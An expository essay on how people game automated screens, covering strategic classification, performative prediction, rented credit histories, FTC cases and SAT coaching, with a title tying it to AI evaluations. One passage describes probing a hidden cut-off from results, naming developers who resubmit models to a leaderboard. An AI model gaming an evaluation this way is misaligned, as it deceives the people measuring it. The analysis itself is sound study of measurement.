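# Paid coaching to pass automated screens, and what it means for AI evaluations

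## How automated screens change the behaviour they measure

An automated screen is a test or statistical model that scores subjects and decides, or helps to decide, which of them pass. The subject may be a person applying for a loan, a web page being ranked in search results, a car in an emissions laboratory or a chatbot being tested before launch. The screen's owner wants to know about some quality of the subject, called the target quality, that nobody can observe when the decision is made. A bank, for example, cannot yet observe whether an applicant will repay a loan. It can observe features, measurable traits such as income or the number of open credit lines, and it has records of earlier customers who did or did not repay. It fits a model to those records to find which features went together with repayment, then uses the model's weights to score new applicants. When passing is valuable,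 subjects have a reason to learn the weights, and businesses have a reason to sell what they know about them.

An automated screen depends on new applicants behaving like past ones, and they may stop doing so once they know what counts. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so in theory an admissions office could use the count. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy them and leave them unread. This is gaming, a change in a feature that leaves the target quality unchanged. If the parents instead raised the child's grades by helping with schoolwork, that would be improvement, because the feature would have risen as a result of a rise in the quality.

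Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The measure's correlation with the quality it stands for came from people who had no reason to care about the measure, and it fails among people who do.

The effect can be sizeable even where the stakes look small. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, and people then under-reported owning one by 16% on a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. It also cites Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility formula for a welfare programme, and the manipulation that followed came to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

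### Strategic classification

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their features, at a cost, to get a better result. Hardt and colleagues model it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier $f$, which assigns every possible set of features either $1$ (accept) or $-1$ (reject). Contestant starts with features $x$, reads $f$, and may exchange $x$ for some other features $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. He chooses the $y$ that gives him the most after costs:

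$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; f(y) - c(x,y).$$

Contestant gains 2 if his classification changes from $-1$ to $1$. If $f$ already accepts him, he leaves his features unchanged. Otherwise he moves to the accepted $y$ with the lowest cost, provided that cost is less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that her verdict on the altered features matches the truth about the original ones, $\Pr[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))]$, where $h$ is the true classification. The model applies $h$ to the original $x$, so nothing Contestant does can make him better qualified, and any change he makes is gaming.

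Jury commits first and knows the costs, so she can work out how everyone would respond to each classifier she might publish and pick the one that does best after they respond. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to do this that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each set of features has its own price, as 50 or 100 books in a house would. For arbitrary costs, they proved that even a good approximation is computationally intractable (NP-hard). They also tested the method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier once there was even a little gaming. However, they had modelled the spammers' costs and could only guess at how accurate the model was.

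In a simple case, the owner of a screen can offset tampering by raising the cut-off in anticipation. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, subjects at 60 or above are qualified, and each subject's score equals their quality unless they tamper with it. Everyone can add up to 10 points, and nobody adds more than they need. With the cut-off at 60, everyone between 50 and 60 raises their score to 60, so ten in every hundred subjects pass when they should not. If the owner moves the cut-off to 70, the screen is accurate again, because subjects below 60 can no longer reach it and everyone at 60 or above still can.

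The gain in accuracy comes at the expense of some qualified subjects, however. Those between 60 and 70, a quarter of all qualified subjects, used to pass without paying anything. They must now pay for up to 10 points of gaming, which gives the owner no new information about them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this the social burden, defined as the minimum each qualified subject would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified subjects. For the example, it is calculated as follows.

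| Cut-off | Unqualified who pass, per 100 subjects | Qualified who fail, per 100 subjects | Social burden, in points per qualified subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 75 | 0 | 5 | 2.8 |

Milli and colleagues proved that the pattern holds whenever it costs more to look like a better prospect and nothing to look like a worse one. As the cut-off rises, accuracy climbs to a peak and then falls, while the burden on qualified people never falls. Any cut-off more accurate than the naive one therefore also puts a greater burden on them. The most accurate cut-off, which earlier work had recommended, is the most burdensome of those worth considering, and they suggest that an owner who cares about both accuracy and burden should often choose one between it and the naive cut-off. In the example, that might be 65, with five undeserved passes and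 a quarter of the burden.

The recovery at 70 also depends on everyone having the same means. Suppose half the subjects can afford the 10 points and the other half can afford none. With a cut-off of 60, five unqualified subjects in a hundred buy a pass. With a cut-off of 70, none do, but five qualified subjects in a hundred fail because they cannot pay. Any cut-off in between produces a mixture of the two errors that still adds up to five. The score now measures means as well as quality, and no cut-off can separate them. Milli and colleagues found a related unfairness, using American credit-score data as a case study. The burden of passing can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group, and the gap between groups widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

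### Retraining and performative prediction

Few owners calculate an anticipatory cut-off. They commonly keep the rule quiet and refit the model when it starts to go wrong. In the example, suppose the owner starts at 60, later learns who was really qualified, and moves the cut-off by whole points to whatever would have worked best on the latest data. This is a generous assumption, since a lender never finds out how the applicants it turned away would have done. After the first round, unqualified subjects are bunched at exactly 60, so the owner moves to 61, which would have shut them out. The bunch re-forms at 61, and the owner moves again. But as the cut-off climbs, more of the bunch are qualified people who have been forced to pay. At 65 they are half of it, and the owner stops because a further rise would turn away more qualified subjects than unqualified ones. Five in a hundred subjects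 still pass who should not, and nothing in the data would lead the owner to 70, where the error disappears.

The general theory comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative when using it changes the data it is meant to predict. Gaming is one way this happens. Another is that a bank may charge a customer it thinks is risky a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road stops being the fastest. The paper treats performativity as broader than Goodhart's law because these drivers aren't manipulating anything.

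Write $\theta$ for the settings of a model, such as its weights or its cut-off. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once the owner has put model $\theta$ to use. With $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the loss, or error, of the model on a case $Z$, a model is performatively stable if

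$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

In words: given the data that this model brings about, no other model would do better, so retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model meets a different standard:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

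Here $\theta$ appears in both places. The owner compares each candidate $\theta$ on the data that would result from using it, and picks the best. In the cut-off example, every value from 65 to 70 is stable because the owner sees no gain in moving from it, but only 70 is optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the chance of heads is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, and the forecast is $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. If forecasts had no effect ($\varepsilon = 0$), the best $\theta$ would be $\mu$. Otherwise the stable value is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one, under squared error, is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, retraining from $\theta = 0.2$ gives 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25, where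 the forecast matches the true chance of heads. The optimum is about 0.33. There the forecast is further from $\tfrac12$ than the true chance is, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the mismatch adds.

Retraining does not always settle. The main theorem gives a condition for when it must, in terms of three quantities:

- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity of the population, is the most that the distribution of data can shift for a given change in the model.
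- $\beta$, the smoothness of the loss, limits how abruptly the loss's slope can change as the model or the data change.
- $\gamma$, the strong convexity of the loss, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and so how firmly the data pin down one best model.

If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

repeated retraining converges, and quickly, to a single stable model. Each round multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so when that number is below one the successive models close in on a point. Put loosely, people must react less strongly to the model than the data hold the model in place.

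Drop any one of the assumptions and there are cases where the process never ends. In the simplest counterexample the outcome is 0 whenever the model forecasts one half or more, and 1 whenever it forecasts less, and retraining swings between 1 and 0 for ever. (The cut-off example falls outside the theorem too, since a verdict that is simply right or wrong has no smooth loss; it happens to settle anyway.)

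Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution that results when subjects drawn from the original population each make their best response to the classifier and keep their true labels. Jury's ideal classifier is then the performative optimum. In their simulation of credit scoring, Perdomo and colleagues let applicants alter features such as the number of open credit lines at a cost of $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$ times the squared change, so each applicant shifts every alterable feature by $\varepsilon$ times its weight. This is the same $\varepsilon$ that has to stay small for retraining to converge. It grows as gaming gets easier, so anything that makes gaming easier, including a coach, makes it less certain that retraining will settle.

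An owner may lose a little or a lot by stopping at a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under fairly strong conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together, within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon/\gamma$. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that the two can lie far apart in general, and give conditions under which an owner can search for the optimum directly. Finding the optimum is harder than finding a stable model because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, an owner can check stability using only the data the model produces, but checking optimality requires knowing what every rival model would have produced. No data set contains people's reactions to a screen that has never been used.

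### A field experiment on phone data

Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment to learn how people would react to an automated screen. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that logged how they used their phones. The app imitated "digital credit" apps, which turn such logs into a credit score. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital credit loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead.

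In some weeks the app paid people for one particular behaviour, such as sending texts, so the researchers could measure how much each behaviour changed for a given reward. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple counts were easier to change than complex patterns such as the variability of call lengths. In the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the later version of the paper, the cost parameter for making calls is about fourteen times the one for sending texts. The researchers used such estimates to build a "strategy-robust" rule. They assumed that people would shift each behaviour in proportion to its weight in the rule and in inverse proportion to its cost, and they chose weights to make the rule accurate after that shift.

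In the test, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted, say, that they had a high income. Some knew only the reward and what would earn it. Others also received the formula in plain language, with so many shillings subtracted for every ten texts and so many added for every ten calls, and sliders for trying out different amounts. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports that disclosing the formula cut the performance of standard rules by 23% and that of the robust rules by 9.3%.

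In this experiment, real people gamed a real rule for money, which is evidence the theory papers lack. Its weakness is that the rule had little accuracy to lose. In the 2020 version, a dozen phone behaviours together explained about 2% of the variation in income and about the same share for intelligence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a screen with a strong signal would withstand gaming.

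### When subjects can also improve

In the models so far, the screen's owner can only lose from people's reactions. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies subjects who can choose between the two. A loan applicant might shuffle spending between credit cards, which only looks good, or take a money-management course, which makes repayment more likely. In the paper's linear version, each feature has a weight in the true standard and a cost per unit of change, and a subject below the cutoff changes whichever feature offers the most weight for the cost.

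If that feature reflects real improvement, the owner can apply the true standard unchanged, and people will respond by becoming qualified. If it is a gaming feature, the owner can raise the cut-off by the amount of gaming that people can afford, as in the move from 60 to 70, and again classify everyone correctly. But Ahmadi and colleagues observe that this may waste an opportunity for real improvement. Suppose subjects in the earlier example could also buy real quality at twice the price, so that they could afford 5 points of it. Those between 55 and 60 could then become qualified. With the cut-off at 70 they don't try, because no affordable mixture of gaming and study would get them there. The screen is perfectly accurate, but there are five fewer good borrowers in every hundred than there might have been. Finding a rule that accepts such people without letting in any gamers is another NP-hard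 problem in the general linear case.

Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, study when a scoring rule can induce the right kind of effort. As Ahmadi and colleagues summarise the result, if any rule that never penalises a better feature can do this, a simple weighted sum can too. More elaborate scoring therefore doesn't help in their setting, where the difficulty is how much effort gaming takes compared with improvement. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* restates the condition from earlier work that some form of improvement must raise the score more per unit of effort than every form of gaming. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, likewise accept that where gaming takes less effort, no single classifier can induce improvement without outside help such as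 a subsidy.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, are more hopeful because they make a different assumption about how gaming and improvement affect a score. Huang and colleagues assume that a point of either raises the score equally, so people always choose whichever takes less effort. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh assume that improvement takes more effort but is more likely to raise the score by a lot, as studying might raise an exam mark further than cheating. A firm that raises its threshold purely to protect itself then also pushes unqualified people towards studying, because cheating probably won't be enough to pass. Which assumption fits has to be settled case by case. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's seems plausible for exams, but much less so for an attic full of books.

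Huang and colleagues propose a series of tests, each slightly harder and better rewarded than the last. Real skill carries over from one test to the next, with some decay, while gaming has to be repeated for each test. Honest effort is therefore the better long-run strategy, even though it is harder than gaming, unit for unit, provided the steps between tests are well chosen. Otherwise gaming remains the better strategy, and completely unqualified subjects can reach very high levels.

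### What the basic models leave out

Hardt and colleagues' Contestant knows the classifier completely and responds to it perfectly, but people do neither. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, showed participants how a classifier weighted its features and gave them a budget to spend on changing those features. Participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important, more so when there were many features or the weights were very unequal. Such mistakes can hurt the screen's owner, because some qualified people make too little effort and fail while some unqualified people make more than they need to and pass. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) uses such findings to argue for replacing the perfect responder with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people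 weigh gains, losses and odds.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) describes the usual situation as one in which people have partial knowledge of the classifier and act on it. Keeping the rule secret doesn't fully prevent this. Hardt and colleagues had already warned that details leak and that outsiders can often reconstruct a classifier from its decisions. An applicant learns very little from one rejection, but someone who has seen a thousand decisions may learn a great deal.

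The Contestant also acts alone and takes no advice. Real subjects sometimes coordinate. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh mention Uber drivers who act together to set off surge pricing, but leave such coordination outside their model. In Nairobi, the researchers found that they had to supply advice. They held focus groups to find the most effective ways of shifting each behaviour and walked every new participant through the possibilities, reasoning that people would eventually find the easy methods themselves. The basic models include nothing like that session. They fix from the start how hard it is for each subject to change a feature, and subjects cannot pay anyone to make it easier.

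## What a paid intermediary adds: the case of rented credit histories

In the United States, people with poor credit records have paid to borrow better ones from strangers. The product is a "tradeline", the industry's word for an account as it appears in a credit report. Anyone with a credit card can add other people to the account as authorised users, who may spend on the card but aren't liable for the debt. Cardholders have traditionally done this for relatives, but brokers began paying them to add strangers. The account's whole history, including the years before the buyer was added, then appeared in the buyer's own credit report. The buyer received no card or account number, and was no more likely than before to repay a loan.

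US Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) studied this practice, known as "piggybacking" or credit renting, in detail in *Credit Where None is Due?* They date the first companies to 2007 and report that buyers paid $1,000 to $2,000, while a cardholder could earn about $200 a month. According to Insurance Journal (2007), the cardholder's payment depended on the quality of the credit line. Brokers looked for accounts between two years and several decades old, often with limits above $50,000.

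### The FICO score and authorised users

The screen in this case was the FICO score, a number from 300 to 850 that thousands of US lenders use in deciding whom to lend to and at what price. Fair Isaac, which has since renamed itself FICO, designs the formula for the score but does not collect the data. Three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) apply the formula to the reports they keep.

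Fair Isaac keeps its exact scoring formula secret but publishes an outline, which Tom Quinn, a vice president of the company, described at a congressional hearing printed as the House Committee on Financial Services' *What Borrowers Need to Know About Credit Scoring Models and Credit Scores* (2008). Payment history contributes about 35% of the score, the level of debt 30%, the length of the credit history 15%, and new applications and the mix of credit types 10% each. Since its launch in 1989, the score had also counted authorised-user accounts, traditionally with the same weight as a person's own. A broker therefore didn't need the exact formula, because an old card with a high limit, a tiny balance and no missed payments affects the three largest factors, which make up about 80% of the score.

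In June 2007 Fair Isaac announced that the next version of its credit score, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. It wanted to protect lenders from a service that misrepresented applicants by selling them credit histories. It expected the new version to predict better even without those accounts, but a year later it put them back.

The obstacle was Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and requires lenders to consider accounts that an applicant's spouse holds and the applicant may use. The Federal Reserve wrote the rule after women complained that they couldn't get credit because the bureaus had recorded joint accounts in their husbands' names alone. But the bureaus' files did not show which authorised users were spouses, so no formula could count these accounts for spouses while ignoring them for strangers. Several banks told Fair Isaac that they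 relied on the FICO score to comply, and Quinn explained in American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* that they would not use a version they had to work around. Quinn told Congress that the company changed its mind after consulting the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission.

VantageScore, a rival score owned by the three bureaus, had never counted authorised users. Its chief executive, Barrett Burns, disputed the legal argument, saying that lenders who used such a model complied with the law just as well.

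Fair Isaac (2008) announced a compromise, a patent-pending method that would keep authorised-user accounts in FICO 08 while "materially reducing" the effect of tampering, but gave no details. Quinn conceded to American Banker that abuse remained possible, since nobody could tell from the data whether an authorised user was a relative or a broker's client. He also conceded that the change would limit how far genuine users could raise their scores, and estimated that up to 50 million people had a legitimate reason to be on someone else's account. Fair Isaac could only discount the feature for everyone, like the owner who raises a cut-off in anticipation of gaming.

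### How much a rented account could change

To estimate what a buyer might gain, Avery and colleagues took the 2003 credit records of 232,467 people and added one imaginary account to each. The account was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments. They then rescored everyone with the Federal Reserve's model, which was built to imitate commercial credit-scoring models. Its scores run from 0 to 100, and one point equals roughly five FICO points.

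| Group | Average score before | Average gain | Rough equivalent in FICO points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50.0 | 6.9 | 35 |
| Oldest account under two years old | 37.9 | 22.4 | 112 |
| No more than two accounts of their own | 44.6 | 19.4 | 97 |
| Two or more missed payments in two years | 11.3 | 5.8 | 29 |

More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest category, moved up to near-prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers moved to prime. Among subprime borrowers with two or more recent missed payments, only 7.9% reached near-prime. The product therefore helped people with little credit history most, although press reports described the typical customer as someone with bad credit.

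These are close to the largest gains a buyer could expect on average, because the imaginary account was better than most. Individual gains could be much larger, up to 400 points under older FICO versions according to American Banker. Nobody knows how many people bought accounts or how often they defaulted. Avery and colleagues considered it difficult or impossible to identify buyers in the bureaus' data. The rating agency Fitch pointed in 2007 to authorised-user accounts in the files of high-scoring mortgage borrowers who defaulted, but over a third of the people in the Federal Reserve's sample had such accounts, so finding them in defaulters' files proves little.

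The same study also tested whether counting the accounts helped separate good borrowers from bad. The economists refitted their model without the accounts and compared the two versions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap at any score between the share of bad borrowers and the share of good borrowers who fall below that score. Dropping the accounts lowered the statistic from 57.1 to 57.0 overall, and from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with no more than two accounts of their own. The data predate the brokers, so they show how useful the accounts were before anyone sold access to them. The accounts helped most with people about whom lenders knew least, who were also among those whose scores a rented account could raise furthest. Deleting the feature would have made little difference to lenders, but it would have taken useful evidence away from people who were new to credit.

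### The cases against the sellers

In October 2008, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued a Florida seller in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (*Federal Trade Commission v. RCA Credit Services, LLC*). According to the court record, the company charged from $500 to more than $3,000 and promised to lift credit scores into the 700s in as little as 30 days. In many instances, the rented account never appeared in the buyer's credit report. One man whose account did appear found that its limit was $3,800 instead of the promised $25,000, and that it raised his score by two or three points at most. The company's own records showed three clients with scores above 700.

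The court ruled against RCA in 2010. FICO supplied an expert witness. Duque-Ribeiro reports in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* that FICO's simulations showed that adding clean, established accounts rarely raised low scores into the 700s quickly. FICO had an interest in this finding, but the Federal Reserve's figures for people with missed payments are consistent with it.

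The trade continued after both FICO 08 and this case. In March 2020 the FTC announced a settlement with BoostMyScore, a Colorado company that charged $325 to $4,000 and advertised gains of 100 to 120 points within two to six weeks. The Federal Reserve's simulation produced roughly that gain for people with short or thin histories, but only about a quarter of it for people with repeated missed payments. The company also coached the cardholders who supplied the histories. The FTC quotes it advising them, if their bank asked too many questions, to promise to call back later and then hang up at once.

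The settlement banned the company from selling fake access to other people's credit and imposed a judgment of $6.6 million, about as much as the business had taken in since 2015. The FTC suspended all but $64,863 because the defendants could not pay. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Credit Repair Company Settles FTC Charges That It Deceived Consumers* (2020), the FTC noted in its complaint that most mortgage underwriters disregard piggybacked accounts, so even a client whose score rose might not have got the mortgage. The FTC's charges were largely about harm to the sellers' own clients through false promises and illegal advance fees. A seller whose product worked as advertised would have harmed lenders instead.

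### Access, pooled results and shared costs

A broker changes how hard it is to acquire a feature, which the basic models treat as fixed. An applicant working alone cannot get a 16-year-old account this month, but the broker could supply one for a fee of perhaps $1,500. It could do this because it had a list of willing cardholders, which was itself valuable. According to a later complaint that Rhode quotes in *FTC Shuts Down Credit Repair Using Tradelines, Piggybacking, and Identity Theft Reports*, BoostMyScore's owner sold a database of 220 cardholders with 524 accounts for $152,500, or about $290 an account.

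Tradeline brokers mostly sold access, since the outline of the formula was public. Where the rule is secret, an intermediary can also work it out from its clients' results. In the running example (all its numbers are illustrative), suppose the cut-off is a whole number from 1 to 100 and the owner reveals only who passed. A single applicant who scores 50 and fails learns that the cut-off is above 50 and little else. A broker with clients at every score can send in one who scores 50, then use the result to choose the next. If the cut-off is 60, the search goes as follows.

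| Score sent in | Result | Cut-offs still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | fail | 51 to 100 |
| 75 | pass | 51 to 75 |
| 63 | pass | 51 to 63 |
| 57 | fail | 58 to 63 |
| 60 | pass | 58 to 60 |
| 58 | fail | 59 or 60 |
| 59 | fail | 60 |

Each result roughly halves the possibilities, and since $2^7 = 128$, seven results are always enough to find the cutoff among 100 values. A broker that can't choose whom to send in learns more slowly. With 100 clients whose scores fall at random, the gap between the highest failing score and the lowest passing one would average about two points. A real credit score depends on many factors and takes more work, but anyone who collects enough results has the same advantage, including a developer who submits many versions of a model to a leaderboard.

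The broker also spreads the cost of working out a screening rule across many clients. Suppose that takes $50,000 of failed applications and analysis, and passing is worth $1,000 to each applicant. No applicant would pay $50,000 alone, but a broker with 500 clients needs only $100 from each. The more lenders use the same score, the more clients can share the cost, so a widely used score attracts coaching that a small lender's private formula might never attract.

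Changing the rule forces the broker to learn it again, but a small change takes few results to learn. If the broker knows that the cut-off has risen by no more than three points, there are four possibilities, and two results are enough to identify the right one. Such a broker could keep up with the owner described earlier, who refits the model and raises the cut-off one point at a time.

### When only some applicants have a coach

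A coach helps those who pay. In the original example, everyone could add up to 10 points, and a cut-off of 70 admitted exactly the qualified applicants, those with a quality of 60 or above. Now suppose half the applicants buy help that lets them add 30 points, while the rest can still add only 10.

| Cut-off | Unqualified who pass, per 100 applicants | Qualified who fail, per 100 applicants | Total misjudged |
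|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 80 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Every cut-off from 70 to 90 misjudges 10% of applicants, and no cut-off does better. The owner can only choose which applicants are misjudged. At 80, a coached applicant with a quality of 51 passes, while an uncoached one with a quality of 69 fails. In the earlier example, half the subjects could gain 10 points and half could gain none, and the unavoidable error was 5%. The gap between the two halves is now 20 points instead of 10, so the error has doubled.

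The trade-off is even only if exactly half the applicants have a coach. If 40% have one, the most accurate cut-off is 70, which lets through eight unqualified clients in every hundred applicants. If 60% have one, the most accurate cut-off is 90, which fails eight qualified people in every hundred applicants because they had no coach. An owner who cares only about accuracy would therefore tolerate coaching while a minority used it, then penalise people without a coach as soon as most applicants had one.

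Raising the cut-off also changes who needs the coach. At a cut-off of 70, the extra 20 points make the difference for applicants with qualities between 40 and 60, all of whom are unqualified. Raising the cut-off to 90 shifts that range to between 60 and 80, where everyone is qualified. The owner's defence against coached applicants therefore gives qualified applicants a reason to hire the coach.

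*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2019) finds that whenever one group faces higher costs of gaming than another, the owner's best rule wrongly admits some members of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some of the disadvantaged one. It also finds that subsidising the group with the higher costs can help only the owner and leave both groups worse off. In the running example, suppose the owner starts with a pass mark of 70 and then makes 30 points affordable to everybody. The owner can now raise the pass mark to 90 and judge everyone correctly. But the coached applicants between 40 and 60 lose their undeserved passes, and qualified applicants in both halves have to buy up to 30 points where 10 used to be enough.

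Paid coaches aren't the only source of such inequality. In Avery and colleagues' sample, 39.5% of white people and 19.9% of black people had at least one authorised-user account. Most of those accounts predated the brokers, so they presumably came from relatives and other people the users knew. A defender of the trade could say that it sold to strangers what better-connected people got free from their families. In the simulation, the imaginary account raised black people's scores by 7.5 points on average and white people's by 5.5. The argument has some force as a complaint about the score, although ordinary authorised-user accounts changed scores by only half a point on average. It is weaker as a defence of the product, because a relative's account can carry real information about a household's finances and a stranger's carries none.

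### Secrecy and randomisation

Hiding the rule can backfire as a defence against coaching, even when no coach is involved. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* calls the extra error from hiding a classifier instead of publishing it the "price of opacity". Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* that the earlier paper was the first to show that this price can be positive. In the running example, suppose the owner sets the cut-off at 70, expecting everyone to add up to 10 points, and then keeps it secret. Qualified people between 60 and 70 who don't know they need more points won't add any, so ten of every hundred applicants fail when they would have passed under a published rule. If the owner really could keep the rule secret from everyone, the cut-off should have stayed at 60.

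Cohen and colleagues consider owners who truthfully disclose only part of their rule, such as a technology firm that tells candidates its interviews will cover lists and binary trees. In a simple case adapted from theirs, two thirds of applicants are qualified, and an unqualified applicant can imitate a qualified one at a cost of three quarters of what passing is worth. If the owner publishes its rule, all the unqualified applicants imitate and it misjudges a third of applicants. Suppose instead that the owner says only that it is using one of two rules, which applicants consider equally likely, and that imitation works under just one of them. Imitating now gives an unqualified applicant a one-in-two chance of passing, which is worth less than the cost, so none of them imitate and the owner judges everyone correctly. Partial disclosure can also help qualified people pass without telling unqualified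 people enough to imitate them. But finding the best disclosure is NP-hard when applicants' prior beliefs can take any form.

All of this depends on applicants not sharing their results. In the two-rule case, a broker could learn which rule was in force from one qualified client's result. The benefit would then go to whoever had access to the broker. Cohen and colleagues cite related work by Bechavod and others in which people learn a hidden scoring rule from the results of people like themselves, and groups with fewer results to learn from end up with unfair outcomes.

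Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, propose a defence that doesn't rely on secrecy. The owner publishes a set of classifiers and the probability of using each, then draws one at random for every decision. Applicants know everything except which classifier they will face. The best random mixture does at least as well as the best single classifier, because always using one classifier is itself a permitted mixture.

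A random mixture of two equally likely classifiers might do better than a single known classifier. In the standard model, turning a certain rejection into a certain acceptance is worth 2, so satisfying only one of the two classifiers is worth 1. Someone who would have to spend 1.5 to satisfy either classifier, and more than 2 to satisfy both, would game a single known classifier but would not try to game the mixture. Those who can satisfy one classifier for less than 1 may still do so, but they pass only half the time. Those who already satisfy one classifier have an even chance of passing and less reason to pay to satisfy the other.

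Geary and Gouk tested pairs of decision trees, which classify through a series of yes-or-no questions, on data about houses, consumer credit and card fraud. At the gaming cost where randomising between two trees helped most, the pairs were 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. They had no advantage when gaming was too expensive for anyone or cheap enough for everyone.

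They then had subjects go through the screen one at a time and share their results with the others, with one report in twenty wrong. On the fraud data, a single hidden tree at first did at least as well as the randomised pair. Within 100 pooled results, its accuracy had fallen below the pair's, to the level it would have had if the owner had published it. Concealment gave a larger initial advantage on the other two data sets, but the randomised pairs finished ahead there too. Subjects could not learn from more observations which tree the owner would draw next.

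Randomisation would probably have done less against rented credit histories. Geary and Gouk point out that it helps most when there are several accurate classifiers that rely on different features, so that gaming one does little to fool the others. A good rented account improved payment history, debt level and length of history together, so it would have raised a score under many different formulas. Repeated attempts also weaken randomisation. Someone who satisfies only one of two equally likely classifiers passes half the time on a single attempt, but has a 75% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and an 88% chance in three. An applicant who can go from lender to lender, or a coach who can keep resubmitting, therefore regains much of the advantage that randomisation removed. Geary and Gouk also acknowledge the fairness objection that two identical applicants may receive different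 answers. And applicants have to trust that the draw is really random, which may require an audit.

None of these papers models a paid coach. Geary and Gouk's subjects share their results for free, Cohen and colleagues give all applicants the same beliefs, and Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan fix each group's costs from the start. The calculations above for a broker's clients extend these models and aren't proved in any of the papers. A fuller model would have to let the coach choose its prices, its clients and how much to tell them, and allow for clients who can't judge what they are buying, as many of RCA's couldn't until they had paid.

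## Test preparation: coaching, memorised questions and purchased questions

Test-preparation companies sell three products: subject teaching, training in the exam's format, and the exam's own questions. A tutor who teaches algebra improves the ability the exam is meant to measure, and the score rises with it. A course on format covers pacing, when to guess and what the instructions mean. Much of this is gaming, but a candidate who misreads unfamiliar instructions scores below their real ability, and an hour's practice makes that score more accurate. Supplying the exam's questions in advance raises the score even of someone who has learned nothing else. Ordinary courses combine subject teaching with format training, so research on coaching mostly measures the two together.

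### What coaching does to SAT scores

The SAT is an exam that many American colleges use in admissions. For decades the Educational Testing Service (ETS) wrote and ran it, and maintained that coaching made little difference. The exam had a math section and a verbal section, each scored from 200 to 800, with a standard deviation of roughly 100 points.

In 1976 the Federal Trade Commission's Boston office began investigating whether coaching schools advertised deceptively. According to The Michigan Daily's *Private coaching schools could boost test scores* (1979), the report found that coached students had gained more than uncoached ones by a statistically significant margin. It argued that if a school could materially raise scores, the exams lacked reliability and validity. ETS had reason to dislike this conclusion, and McKibben's *Release of Report on Testing Would Contradict ETS Claims*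 (1978) had quoted testing experts who thought the company might be powerful enough to block the report's release.

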